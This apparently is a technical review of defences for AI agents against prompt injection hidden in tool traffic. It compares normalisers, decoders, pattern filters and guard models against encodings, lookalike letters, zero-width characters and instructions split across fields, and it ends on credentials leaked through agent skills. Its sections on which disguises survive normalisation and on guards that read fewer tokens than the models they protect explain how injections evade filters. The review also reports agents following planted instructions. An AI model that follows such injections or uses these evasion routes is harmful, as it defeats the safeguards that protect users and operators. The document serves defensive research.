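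The filter must also decode the right messages. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding base64 and URL encoding before matching patterns, but only for the user's own input. Documents that the chatbot retrieves go through a simpler scanner. An agent that reads web pages needs the decoder most for its tool results.

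### A formula for recognising base64

Shavit (2026), in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, describes a detector that splits a text into pieces and has a language model judge each one. A second model directs the work by writing code. Before splitting the text, the detector applies this test:

`IsBase64Like(x) = 1{|x_strip| ≥ N} · 1{ratio_b64(x) ≥ δ}`

Here x is the input and |x_strip| is its length after the detector normalises whitespace. The ratio is the share of the input's characters that belong to the base64 alphabet, and N and δ are thresholds. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if the text is long enough and consists largely of base64 characters. If the text also decodes successfully, all later steps use the decoded version. The detector handles no other encoding.

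The threshold δ has to be high, because every English letter belongs to the base64 alphabet. In "pass the salt", 11 of the 13 characters (85%) belong to it. The formula also measures the whole input. If a web page has 2,000 characters and the same share of letters, replacing 100 of its characters with base64 raises the ratio only from 85% to about 86%. The test therefore suits a message that is entirely base64, while searching for runs of base64 characters works better for an encoded sentence in the middle of a page.

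If the model calls do not flag the decoded text, the detector searches the decoded bytes for typical attack words. If it finds none, it tests how readable the text is. A match or low readability changes the verdict to malicious.

Gitleaks does the opposite and ignores unreadable output. Such output is reasonable to suspect because it could be a further layer in an encoding that the filter does not know, but it could also be an image. Shavit estimated false alarms with 200 harmless prompts written by a language model. These probably contained few base64 images, if any, so the rule could perform much worse on tool traffic.

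### Encoded data in ordinary traffic

Many formats, including the JSON of MCP messages, can carry only text, so images, sound and other binary data must be encoded, usually in base64. An agent that takes a screenshot through an MCP tool receives it as a base64 string that can be hundreds of thousands of characters long.

According to GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret*, programs also use base64 for JSON Web Tokens, a common kind of login token, and for encrypted data. Digital signatures and email attachments often use base64 too. Some encoded strings are themselves credentials, such as the 88-character keys for Microsoft's Azure storage. URL encoding is even more common, because a web search for two words usually needs it to encode the space between them. Nearly every web page contains HTML entities.

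Encoding is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and if a filter flagged all base64, almost all of its alerts would be false alarms.

The decoded content is far better evidence. An image decodes to bytes that begin with a known file signature, and a web token decodes to a few named fields. A decoded command to ignore earlier instructions is suspicious, particularly in a product description, where there is hardly any reason to encode prose. A second layer of encoding is only moderately suspicious because it can arise by accident, for instance when a program puts an already encoded address into another.

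### Limits on depth, size and time

Text in base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding gets shorter every time a filter decodes it, so repeated decoding always ends. According to Gitleaks, decoding barely increases scanning time, and a high depth limit adds no work because the tool runs only as many decoding rounds as the text requires.

However, an attacker can write text that takes a great many rounds to decode, and a depth limit protects the filter from this. Base64 soon becomes impractical for such an attack because every layer adds about a third to the length: "pass the salt" grows to 336 characters after ten layers and 6,016 after twenty. Repeated URL encoding is much more compact. Each further layer adds only two characters to an encoded character, so a text of 1,000 characters could need about 500 rounds.

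A small compressed file can grow by a factor of about a thousand when unpacked and fill the filter's memory, an attack known as a zip bomb. The filter therefore needs size limits, and it has to enforce them while it unpacks, because by the end the memory may already be full. By default, pleno-dlp unpacks nested archives to a depth of four and allows 50 MiB per file and 200 MiB in total.

A live proxy also needs a time limit because the agent waits for each message.

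When a filter reaches a limit, it has not shown that the rest of the text is harmless. If it forwards the message anyway, an attacker only has to exceed the limit. Blocking every such message is safer but would stop many large downloads. The sensible response depends on which limit the filter reached:

- Text that can still be decoded after four or five layers is very rare in honest traffic, so the filter can block it.
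- Large files are common. The filter can withhold the unchecked part, tell the agent that it has done so, and let the rest through.
- A timeout may only mean that the computer is busy. The filter can try once more and then treat the message like a file that is too large.

In all three cases the log should record that the inspection was incomplete.

### What a scanner without a decoder caught

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets software agents shop and pay for people. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) showed in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that a merchant's product description can manipulate such an agent, and they built a defence. The main part of the defence compares the signed purchase with what the merchant displayed. A secondary part, the input scanner, reads the merchant's text before the agent does.

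The scanner makes three checks. It compares the text with a set of harmless examples, searches it with 13 regular expressions, and looks for telling combinations, such as two email addresses together with a phrase about payment. The most severe result decides. It has no separate decoding step, and the results for different disguises were as follows:

| Result | Disguise |
|---|---|
| Caught | Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, zero-width characters, fullwidth letters, HTML entities, prose in six languages other than English, text inside code blocks or HTML comments |
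| Partly caught | Names and addresses split across several fields |
| Missed | Base64, URL encoding |
| Not tested | Compressed data inside base64, scripts inside data addresses in HTML, double URL encoding |

These results are yes-or-no entries, not detection rates, so "caught" does not mean the scanner stops every attack of that kind. The pattern still makes sense, because a lookalike letter may defeat one regular expression but leaves most of the text intact for the other checks, while Base64 leaves none of the original words.

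Louck and colleagues recommend adding decoders that run repeatedly until the text stops changing, and scanning the text again after each round of decoding. They also prove that adding a check to the scanner can never turn a block into a pass, because the scanner always uses the most severe result. Adding a decoder as another check could therefore increase recall and false alarms, but could not reduce either.

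The scanner already blocked some harmless text. In a test of 50 harmless samples, including long product descriptions, return policies, foreign-language text and technical documentation, it blocked six, or 12%. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%. Two of the errors came from a pattern for Hebrew commands that matched ordinary policy text, two from program code that mentioned payments, and two from tutorials with numbered steps. The scanner had blocked none of 1,000 harmless shopping carts.

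All of these false alarms occurred without a decoder, so they can't be used to estimate how many more a decoder would cause. They do show that harmless shopping carts are too uniform to be a good test. The researchers predict that adjustments will bring the rate down to 2% or less with real merchants.

### Asking a person about shell commands

Shell commands are harder to decode than web pages because the shell is a programming language. A command can assemble another command from pieces or decode one while it runs. A filter might have to run the command to find out what it will do, which is what the filter should prevent.

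*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines limited normalisation with human review. It checks each of an agent's tool calls against lists of permitted and forbidden actions. For shell commands, it first looks for signs of obfuscation, including characters written as numeric codes, a base64 tool whose output feeds into another command, unusual quotation marks and backslashes, and instructions to run text as code. It then removes quotation marks and backslashes and fills in simple variables, so that it can match its rules against a more standard command. The paper does not describe decoding the base64.

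A weighted score places the command in one of four levels: none, low, medium or high. Commands rated medium or high wait for the user's approval. If the user refuses or does not answer in time, ClawGuard blocks the command. ClawGuard can therefore stop a command even when it has no decoder for the encoding, as long as the command shows some sign of obfuscation.

The weights need to be set carefully because many of these signs also occur in ordinary work. For example, developers routinely insert the output of one command into another, perhaps to put today's date in a file name. If the system asks about every such command, users will soon approve without reading. In their security experiments, Zhao and colleagues automatically refused every request for approval, which is stricter than a real user would be. Their results therefore cannot show whether users would stop reading the requests, or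 how well people tell a harmful encoded command from a harmless one.

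## How much does normalisation improve detection, and what does it cost?

The direct way to measure the effect of normalisation is to run a filter on the same messages with and without the normaliser. Few published tests do this. Most evaluate only the complete filter, so readers cannot tell how much of its success comes from normalisation. In an unusually detailed example, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited CASCADE, their own filter for MCP traffic, and published its decision on each of 5,000 test messages.

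### CASCADE's rule engine

CASCADE has several layers, and all of them run on local hardware. Its rule engine processes a text as follows:

1. It repairs characters. It applies NFKD, which splits characters as NFKC does but leaves letters and accents apart, and then replaces lookalike letters and reverses leetspeak.
2. It decodes seven encodings: base64, hexadecimal, octal, URL encoding, HTML entities, Unicode escape codes and ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet.
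3. It produces four views of the text: the original, the normalised text, a version with repeated characters compressed, and a lowercase version.
4. It tries 93 regular expressions on every view.

The patterns fall into seven categories, including direct and indirect injection, tool abuse and data exfiltration. The engine calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 using the matches and 50 weaker signal terms. It flags the text if the score is above 50 or if it recognises a type of injection.

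Of the 5,000 messages, 3,479 were hostile and 1,521 harmless. The rule engine on its own flagged 2,124 of the hostile messages, a recall of 61.05%, and 92 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 6.05%. With seven decoders and 372 pattern searches (93 patterns on four views), the engine took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per message on a laptop, and 95% of messages took no more than 2.52 milliseconds.

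Searching the original as well protects against bad repairs, but each extra view also gives the patterns another chance to match harmless text.

### The full pipeline

The full pipeline also compares each message with 565 example texts by meaning. As noted earlier, its results depend on whether referrals to a person count as flags:

| | Rule engine alone | Pipeline, referrals count as flags | Pipeline, only blocks count |
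|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 61.05% | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| False-positive rate | 6.05% | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| Share of all messages referred | None | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Median time per message | 0.63 ms | 11.59 ms | 11.59 ms |

At the setting with a false-positive rate of 1.51%, the pipeline stopped only 28 of the 3,479 hostile messages by itself and left nearly all the others to a person.

The rise in recall from 61% to 95% doesn't measure the benefit of the added stages either, because the pipeline used a different rule module from the one tested alone. The pipeline's module flagged 83.53% of the hostile messages and 52.66% of the harmless ones. The later stages added some detections, but they mainly removed that module's false alarms.

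In another run, a local language model reviewed 1,628 of the referred messages, taking about 2.5 seconds each. It blocked 1,492 of them, including 49 harmless ones, which reduced the share of messages referred to a person to 38.6%. It also classified 90 messages as not malicious, but the pipeline's policy did not let it release them.

Without this model, the pipeline blocked 23 harmless messages, all because of a guard meant to detect leaked credentials in responses. The test contained no responses, so the pipeline gave the guard the first 100 characters of each incoming message instead. Words such as "password", "token" and "secret" triggered the guard, even though messages that mention passwords rarely contain one. It blocked, for example, a question about resetting a forgotten password and a request for advice on choosing strong passwords.

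### Limits of the audit

The audit includes no run without normalisation, so it doesn't show how much of the 61.05% recall depends on the repairs and decoders. About 77% of the texts contain only ASCII characters, which NFKD and lookalike mapping leave unchanged.

The rule engine has a decoder for URL encoding, yet it flagged only 449 (54%) of the 826 hostile texts whose opening contains the URL-encoded word "ignore". This suggests that decoding alone is not enough, since it can at best reveal a word that the patterns must still flag as suspicious.

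The developers also used the test messages to build and adjust CASCADE, so the results are probably better than they would be on new messages. In addition, about two thirds of the test messages consist of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, four of which occur only with hostile texts and the fifth only with harmless ones. A rule that matched only the four hostile wrappers would achieve 72.84% recall with no false positives, which is better than the 93 patterns did.

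On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the rule engine's recall falls to 43.48%, while its false-positive rate stays at about 6%. The pipeline reaches 85.84% recall on these texts if referrals count as flags, but its false-positive rate rises to 21.13%. These figures probably better indicate how CASCADE would perform elsewhere, although the developers had used these texts too.

### False alarms in real traffic

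About 70% of the test messages were hostile, so 95.85% of the rule engine's flags were correct. In real traffic, hostile messages are much rarer. Suppose an agent's tools exchange 100,000 messages with it, of which 100 are hostile, and the rule engine performs as it did in the test:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 61 | 6,044 |
| Not flagged | 39 | 93,856 |

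Only about 1% of the 6,105 alarms would be genuine. Better decoding could not increase this share much, because an engine that caught all 100 hostile messages would still raise 6,044 false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine at the present recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, a hundredth of its current value.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to help decide whether to add a normalisation step. If a new decoder catches ten more of the 100 hostile messages but raises the false-positive rate by half a percentage point, it adds about 500 false alarms.

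The pipeline would refer a smaller share of real traffic than the 68.5% it referred in the test, since most of those messages were hostile. It referred 10.2% of the harmless messages (155 of 1,521). At that rate, a person would have to read about 10,200 harmless messages out of the 100,000, which would take about 170 hours at a minute each.

The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text scanned. Louck and colleagues' shopping scanner blocked 12% of varied harmless samples but no ordinary carts.

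With so many false alarms, blocking every flagged message would make an agent hard to use. The rule engine is better suited to choosing messages for a slower check. A review model that takes 2.5 seconds per message would need about 69 hours to check all 100,000 in sequence, but only about 4 hours to check the 6,105 that the engine flagged. The 39 hostile messages that the engine missed would still go unchecked.

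### Web pages with and without normalisation

Several studies compare results with and without normalisation, but no published study seems to have done so on traffic between an agent and its tools. The closest substitute is a benchmark in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) for systems that retrieve web pages and have a language model answer questions from them.

The benchmark has 6,200 pages modelled on social media, with instructions planted in five kinds of places. Guo and Wei measured how often the model followed a planted instruction. In one condition, they applied NFKC normalisation and removed invisible characters before the system stored the pages. No filter searched the pages for suspicious phrases, so the test measures the effect of rewriting the text the model receives.

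| Location of the instruction | Attack success without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| Average | 24.9% | 21.3% |

Normalisation cut the success of zero-width attacks by two thirds and had almost no effect on the rest. The invisible characters presumably encoded the instruction, because if they had only separated visible letters, removing them would have made the text easier to read. Instructions in the other four places consist mostly of ordinary letters, which a normaliser doesn't change. Removing hidden elements from the page's code, a separate step, worked much better on three of those four and reduced the average success rate to 13.1%.

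Normalisation added 5 milliseconds to a median response time of 1,005 milliseconds, and removing hidden elements added 31 milliseconds. Guo and Wei measured the effect on ordinary use only with both steps applied, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points.

They also tested 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and product documentation. Normalisation reduced attack success on these pages from 22.7% to 19.1%, and from 28.9% to 22.2% when the attackers adapted their instructions.

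### Normalising messages and normalising training data

Some filters use a trained classifier instead of patterns. Disguised characters make a classifier less accurate because they split familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. The clearest evidence on whether normalisation restores accuracy comes from the related field of detecting AI-written text.

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, normalised a detector's training texts, its test texts, both or neither. They tested each version on RAID, a benchmark with clean and altered copies of the same documents. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that the detector found when it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones:

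| | Test texts unchanged | Test texts normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unchanged texts | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Trained on normalised texts | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Normalising the training texts turned many disguised copies back into their originals, and routine deduplication then discarded these copies. In a sample of RAID, deduplication removed 35.4% of the texts. The detector never learned what disguised text looks like, and it performed badly on disguised text that hadn't been normalised first.

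The evidence is weaker when the test texts are also normalised. Training on unchanged texts was then better by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance, because three training runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.68 points. The 14-point difference in the column for unchanged test texts is harder to explain by chance. The comparison between unchanged and normalised test texts is more reliable because both results in each row come from the same trained model.

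Almost all the benefit came from two of the twelve categories of text in RAID, those with lookalike letters and those with zero-width spaces:

| | Lookalike letters found | Zero-width spaces found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on normalised texts, test texts unchanged | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Trained on unchanged texts, test texts unchanged | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Trained on unchanged texts, test texts normalised | 96.98% | 96.98% |

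Normalising the test texts lowered detection slightly in nine other categories, by 0.09 to 0.24 points. It made practically no difference on two collections without disguised characters. Mady and colleagues saw the same pattern in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training for this task.

A developer who trains an injection classifier should therefore keep disguised examples in the training data and normalise each message before classifying it. How much this would improve a filter for tool traffic depends on how many of the attacks it faces use these two disguises.

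### The choice of repairs

The word "normalisation" in a product description is a poor guide to its effect on detection. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), lookalike letters let 41% of machine-written texts escape a detector. NFKC normalisation left that figure at 41% because it does not map letters between alphabets.

A larger lookalike table is not always better. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared the Unicode Consortium's full list, which has 1,861 entries that lead to ASCII characters, with a table of 47 pairs that they had chosen for the attack in question. They tested both with nine detectors of AI-written text:

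| | 47 pairs | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection afterwards, relative to clean text | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Clean documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list repaired more letters but also changed ordinary ones, such as the capital I. A pattern filter can apply the same changes to its search phrases, but a trained detector has learned from normal spelling, so the changes make harmless text look unlike the text it was trained on.

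Shill and Nandi also found that normalisation can *reduce* false alarms. One detector flagged 98.5% of human-written texts after the researchers inserted zero-width characters into them, but only 1.0% once they removed the characters. Harmless web pages can contain invisible characters too, so normalisation might also reduce false alarms from a trained injection filter.

In many of these results, the researchers knew which obfuscations the normaliser had to undo. In *Baszta* (2026), six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of a Polish safety classifier's predictions, and normalisation reduced this to 3.0%. The paper acknowledges that the normaliser reverses alterations the researchers made themselves.

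Cleaning programs work much better when they are written with knowledge of the disguises they will face. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested a model that assigns one of several labels to a text. Unicode disguises made the model lose 34.9% of its correct answers. A cleaning program written with the list of disguises in mind reduced the loss to 1.5%. Another, with rules based on only a few of the attacks and fixed before the tests, reduced it to 23.7%. Neither program changed the model's overall accuracy on clean text. Both also deleted suspicious sentences, but this probably mattered little here because most of the Unicode disguises contained no instruction.

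A developer cannot know every disguise in advance, so the weaker result is the more realistic forecast for new attacks.

### Decoding for a safety model

Evidence on decoders comes mainly from guards, which are models that judge whether a user's request is harmful. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoding layer in front of a guard. The layer reverses base64 and a simple letter-shifting cipher, and translates Zulu into English. In tests of ten attack methods on 1,879 harmful prompts, the decoder contributed 18.58 percentage points to the share of attacks blocked, while additional training of the guard contributed 34.66. The decoder probably helped much more than this average on the encodings it can reverse, because most of the ten methods used other tricks.

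A language model can also decode a disguised request by restating it in plain words. This covers more disguises but can lose information. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five guards on harmful requests in eleven forms, some text and some images. The guards alone blocked an average of 43.4% of requests wrapped in program code, but they blocked only 18% to 27% after a model restated the requests. The restatement apparently removed details that the guards relied on.

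Averages over attack methods also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try all eleven forms and needs only one to succeed. On one of the two models tested, at least one form succeeded for 66% of harmful requests with the best guard alone, and for 68% with the best combination of guard and decoder. On the other model, the decoder lowered the figure from 82% to 70%.

Checking the text both before and after decoding worked better, reducing the figure to 43% to 69%, depending on the guard and the model. The system also refused more harmless requests in every combination tested, and with most guards it refused 83% to 91% of them. These requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rate on ordinary tool traffic should be much lower.

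## Which disguises survive normalisation?

A disguise survives normalisation if the agent's model can read it but the normaliser cannot reverse it. A normaliser can reverse only the disguises its developers programmed it to handle, while the model has learned from a vast amount of text and may understand many others.

### Disguises with and without a fixed inverse

A disguise has a fixed inverse if a rule can restore the original text without any knowledge of what the text means. Base64 has a fixed inverse because decoding always returns the exact bytes that were encoded. A paraphrase such as "Could you hand me the white shaker?" makes the same request as "pass the salt", but no such rule turns one into the other, and the request can be worded in countless other ways.

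Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. One of its six classes is obfuscation, which keeps an instruction's meaning but changes its form so that inspection misses it. The class has eight techniques. PIAtlas does not sort them by whether a filter can reverse them, but its definitions make this fairly easy to judge:

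| Technique | Fixed inverse? |
|---|---|
| Altered characters | Yes for invisible characters and known lookalikes; not for misspellings or words drawn with punctuation marks |
| Encodings and ciphers | Yes if the filter knows the rule |
| Another language | No; translation depends on meaning |
| Splitting into fragments | Only if the filter knows how the pieces fit together |
| Burying in irrelevant text | No; the instruction may already be in plain words |
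| Meaningless strings that influence the model | No; they contain no hidden sentence |
| Rewording | No |
| Writing the instruction as data or code | Partly; a program can read the format but not the intention |

A filter can undo a reversible disguise only if it can find the inverse. A cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places has only 25 versions in the English alphabet, so a filter can try them all. A cipher that can replace each letter with any other has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible alphabets, too many to try one by one. The text may also include decoding instructions in ordinary prose, which a model can follow but a filter that only runs a list of decoders can't.

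Splitting a phrase across fields works as a disguise because the model reads all the fields of a tool result together. If a product's title contains "pass the" and its description contains "salt", a filter that checks each field separately misses the phrase. The filter could join fields before searching, but ten fields make 90 ordered pairs, and the phrase may be in three pieces. Louck and colleagues' shopping scanner caught only some of the names and addresses that the researchers had split this way.

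Attackers can also combine techniques, only some of which the normaliser removes. Reversing lookalike letters largely restored the performance of Shill and Nandi's detectors, but when the attack had also swapped words, the detectors regained only 16% to 91% of their performance on clean text. Cleaning helps even less when attackers bury an instruction by flooding the input. In Khan and P's tests, these attacks succeeded 21.6% of the time without cleaning, 21.4% with one cleaning program and 26.6% with the other.

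Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in only 5% of 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, but in 69% of 4,000 from a competition. The competitors attacked a defended email assistant and could adjust their attempts. Tests built on the benchmarks may therefore contain far too little obfuscation. But the 69% includes rewording and translation, so a normaliser could have undone only a smaller share. Nor is the 69% evidence that obfuscation works, since only about 2% of the competition's distinct submissions achieved their goal. Of thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, one used obfuscation and another had a variant that did.

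### What a lookalike table misses

A table of lookalikes reliably restores the letters it contains. translit's documentation reports that the library restored every text in a test with 36 lookalike pairs, each matching a Latin letter with a Cyrillic or Greek one, all from the Unicode Consortium's list. The documentation also compares the library's data with more than 8,000 lookalikes that researchers found with deep learning in 2020. About 89% of the letters among them are not in the Consortium's list.

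A longer table would still map each character to a single replacement, but the right letter can depend on the word. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin scams. In those emails, the Greek α stood for a, o, u, d, g or q.

Lee and colleagues restored 26,591 disguised sentences from these emails by hand, so that they had correct versions for comparison. They also took 298,989 undisguised sentences and disguised them with a program. They then tested five ways of restoring the text. The table below gives the share of words that were correct afterwards:

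| Method | Real disguises | Real and artificial disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike table | 55.2% | 35.5% |
| Optical character recognition | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, a general language model | 71.7% | 52.0% |
| Small language model trained for the task | 99.8% | 95.7% |

The trained model does so well because it uses the surrounding letters to predict what a strange character stands for. Given "p?ss the salt", it can infer that the missing letter is probably an a, even if the character in its place has several possible meanings.

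The percentages count all words, including the roughly 42% that had no disguised letters. Leaving the text unchanged would therefore have scored about 42%, more than the lookalike table achieved on the combined set. The table probably damaged some ordinary words or changed the spacing. Because the measure compares words by position, one extra space can make every later word count as wrong.

This comparison somewhat understates what the normalisers in earlier sections can do. Lee and colleagues used only SimChar, an automatically compiled table, instead of the Unicode Consortium's list, and their method had no other steps. Many of the real disguises were vowels with added accents, which a filter can simply remove.

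The trained model's score on the combined set fell to 56.3% when it learned from only 1% of the sentences, so it too depends on having seen similar disguises. It still reached 97.0% on the real emails, perhaps because scammers reuse the same text. The model made more mistakes when several disguised letters were next to each other. All the test sentences contained disguises, so the results don't show how often the model would alter ordinary text.

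### When the filter and the model read different texts

A disguise can survive a filter that is able to reverse it if the model receives or reconstructs a different text from the one the filter checked. This can happen when two decoders handle errors differently. Some base64 decoders reject a string with invalid characters, while others skip those characters and decode the rest. If the filter's decoder is strict and the one in the agent's shell is lenient, the agent can recover an instruction that the filter never checked.

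Length is another disguise that survives normalisation. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that most guard models read about 512 tokens at a time, while the models they protect can accept hundreds of thousands. A guard that read only the first 512 tokens of a 20,000-token web page would check less than 3% of it. Splitting the page into 40 pieces covers all of it, but the guard then judges each piece separately and can miss an instruction spread over several.

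Models also differ in which hidden characters they can read. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions using either zero-width characters or tag characters. When the models had a tool for running code and a hint about the hidden text, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 reached 100% with tag characters but only 48% to 68% with zero-width ones. Graves suspects the companies' tokenizers handle these characters differently, but did not examine the tokenizers. An operator who changes the model behind a filter should therefore test the filter again.

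Web firewalls have the same problem when a server decodes an address one more time than they do. Network intrusion detection systems have it at a lower level, where data travel in numbered packets that can overlap. Operating systems have differed in which copy of the overlapping data they keep, so the monitor and the computer it protects could assemble different messages from the same packets.

One remedy there is to rewrite ambiguous traffic before anything else reads it, so that only one interpretation remains. A filter for agents can do something similar by rejecting malformed encodings and forwarding exactly the text it inspected. As with rewriting characters, this works only where the agent does not need the original.

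### When is an encoded instruction dangerous?

An encoded instruction can do harm only if the agent understands it and follows it. Agents usually don't follow injected instructions, even when the model can read them. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a competition with about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. About 3% succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

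Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, looked at understanding separately. The study put 300 harmful requests into seven forms and gave them to five small models that anyone can download. A larger model then judged whether each response showed understanding and whether it gave harmful help. Five of the forms compare as follows:

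| Form of the request | Misunderstood | Harmful help given |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Invisible characters added | 0.7% | 17.2% |
| Lookalike letters | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Digits for letters | 36.5% | 2.4% |
| Base64 | 65.6% | 0.1% |

Base64 made the models much less harmful, mainly because they could not read it. In 343 cases, the models had given harmful help when the request was in plain text. When the same requests were in base64, the models misunderstood 299, handled 34 safely, and gave 10 responses that were too unclear to judge. Mistral 7B, for instance, gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to an encoded request about a database attack. Invisible and lookalike characters barely affected understanding, so removing them before text reaches a small model is more urgent than decoding base64.

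These results probably understate the danger of base64 for stronger models. Llama 3.2 3B misunderstood 92% of the base64 requests, but the larger Llama 3.1 8B misunderstood only 27%. All five models ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse at reading. The judge may also have overcounted the failures. A person checked 29 of its "misunderstood" labels for the harder forms and agreed with 19.

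Maddula tested harmful requests from a user, not instructions in tool results, where the risk could be higher or lower. Models learn to refuse requests for help with crime, but this training offers less protection against an injected instruction to forward an email, which looks harmless in itself. The risk could also be lower, because the base64 prompts told the model to decode the text and follow it. Without that request, a model may be less likely to decode a string it finds on a web page.

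Graves's experiment shows how much such a request matters. The hidden instructions were harmless and merely asked for a different answer to the trivia question. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed them as follows:

| | No hint about the hidden text | Full decoding instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for running code | At most 1.1% | Not given separately |
| Tool for running code | 0% to 11% | Up to about 100% for the most susceptible models |

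With the tool, the models could write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising them. But they rarely did unless they were told to. The decoding instructions were in the system prompt, which the owner of a web page can't change. Graves notes that an attacker who controls a tool's description might be able to put such instructions there.

An encoded instruction is therefore most dangerous when an agent can run code and some other text tells it to decode what it finds. The model must be able to read that other text, so a filter has a second chance to detect the attack by looking for requests to decode and obey. But an attacker can reword the request, and more capable models may need less prompting than the ones Graves tested.

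### Detecting unusual text without decoding it

A filter can detect that text looks unusual without decoding it. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose a simple test that uses the model's tokenizer. Most tokenizers learn their units by repeatedly merging pairs of symbols that often occur together, so a common word becomes one token. Encoded text contains few of these familiar sequences, so the tokenizer splits it into many short tokens. The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

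In one of their examples, an English passage of 613 characters takes up 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer. The same passage takes up 294 tokens when a cipher shifts each letter by three places:

- Plain English: 613 / 128 ≈ 4.8 characters per token
- Shifted letters: 613 / 294 ≈ 2.1 characters per token

The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the first version and flags the second, without needing to identify the cipher.

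Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter with four tokenizers on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each: base64, binary digits, shifted letters, reversed text and letters replaced with digits. It distinguished disguised from ordinary prompts with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy. They chose each threshold to suit these same prompts and describe no separate test set, so accuracy on new text may be lower. In their comparison, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, did not clearly separate the two groups on its own, and it requires running a model.

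An average over a whole page would hide a short encoded passage. At the ratios from the example, 4,000 characters of plain English take up about 835 tokens and 200 characters of shifted text about 96, so a page containing both averages 4,200 / 931 ≈ 4.5 characters per token, well above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest moving a small window over the text and calculating the ratio at each position. With a window of five tokens, this page has 927 positions, each of which could raise a false alarm.

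Languages such as Chinese and Arabic also cause false alarms, because they have few characters per token even when undisguised. The proposed solution is to run the text through the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. This tokenizer often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes on its own to at least one character. The filter adds up the lengths of the decoded tokens and divides by the length of the text. This ratio is 1 for ordinary English and for encodings such as base64, but greater than 1 for Chinese and Arabic. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, so its ratio is at least 2. The filter can then apply its threshold only to texts with a ratio of 1, which leaves disguised Chinese or Arabic unchecked.

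Tool traffic would be much harder to filter than English prompts. Base64 screenshots, file checksums, login tokens, tables of numbers and compressed program code all probably have few characters per token, and Zychlinski and Kainan give no results for code, logs or JSON. API keys would set off the filter too. A proxy could reduce these false alarms by first decoding what it can, exempting images, and applying the filter only to fields that should contain prose. A long string with two characters per token is suspicious in a product description but normal in a checksum field.

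The method lets a filter detect encodings it has no decoder for. It does little against disguises made of ordinary words, because a paraphrase, a buried instruction or a sentence split between two fields has about as many characters per token as any other English text.

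## How does a filter recognise a secret in tool traffic?

### Secrets in tool results

A study of agent skills shows how secrets get into tool results. Skills are packages of written instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent a new ability.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on a marketplace called SkillsMP. They narrowed the sample down in three steps:

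1. A program searched the instructions and code for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with the coding agent Claude Code and planted fake keys for the skill to find. They tested every skill three times under ordinary conditions and three times with a hostile instruction in the material it read. In 1,427 cases, they saw signs of a leak.
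3. Three of the researchers reviewed all 1,427 by hand.

Of the 520 skills with confirmed leaks, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. In 352 of the careless ones (80.5%), the code exposed credentials in its output, mostly through debugging messages developers had forgotten to remove. The agent program captures whatever a script prints and adds it to the model's context. One Google Workspace skill printed the user's login tokens this way.

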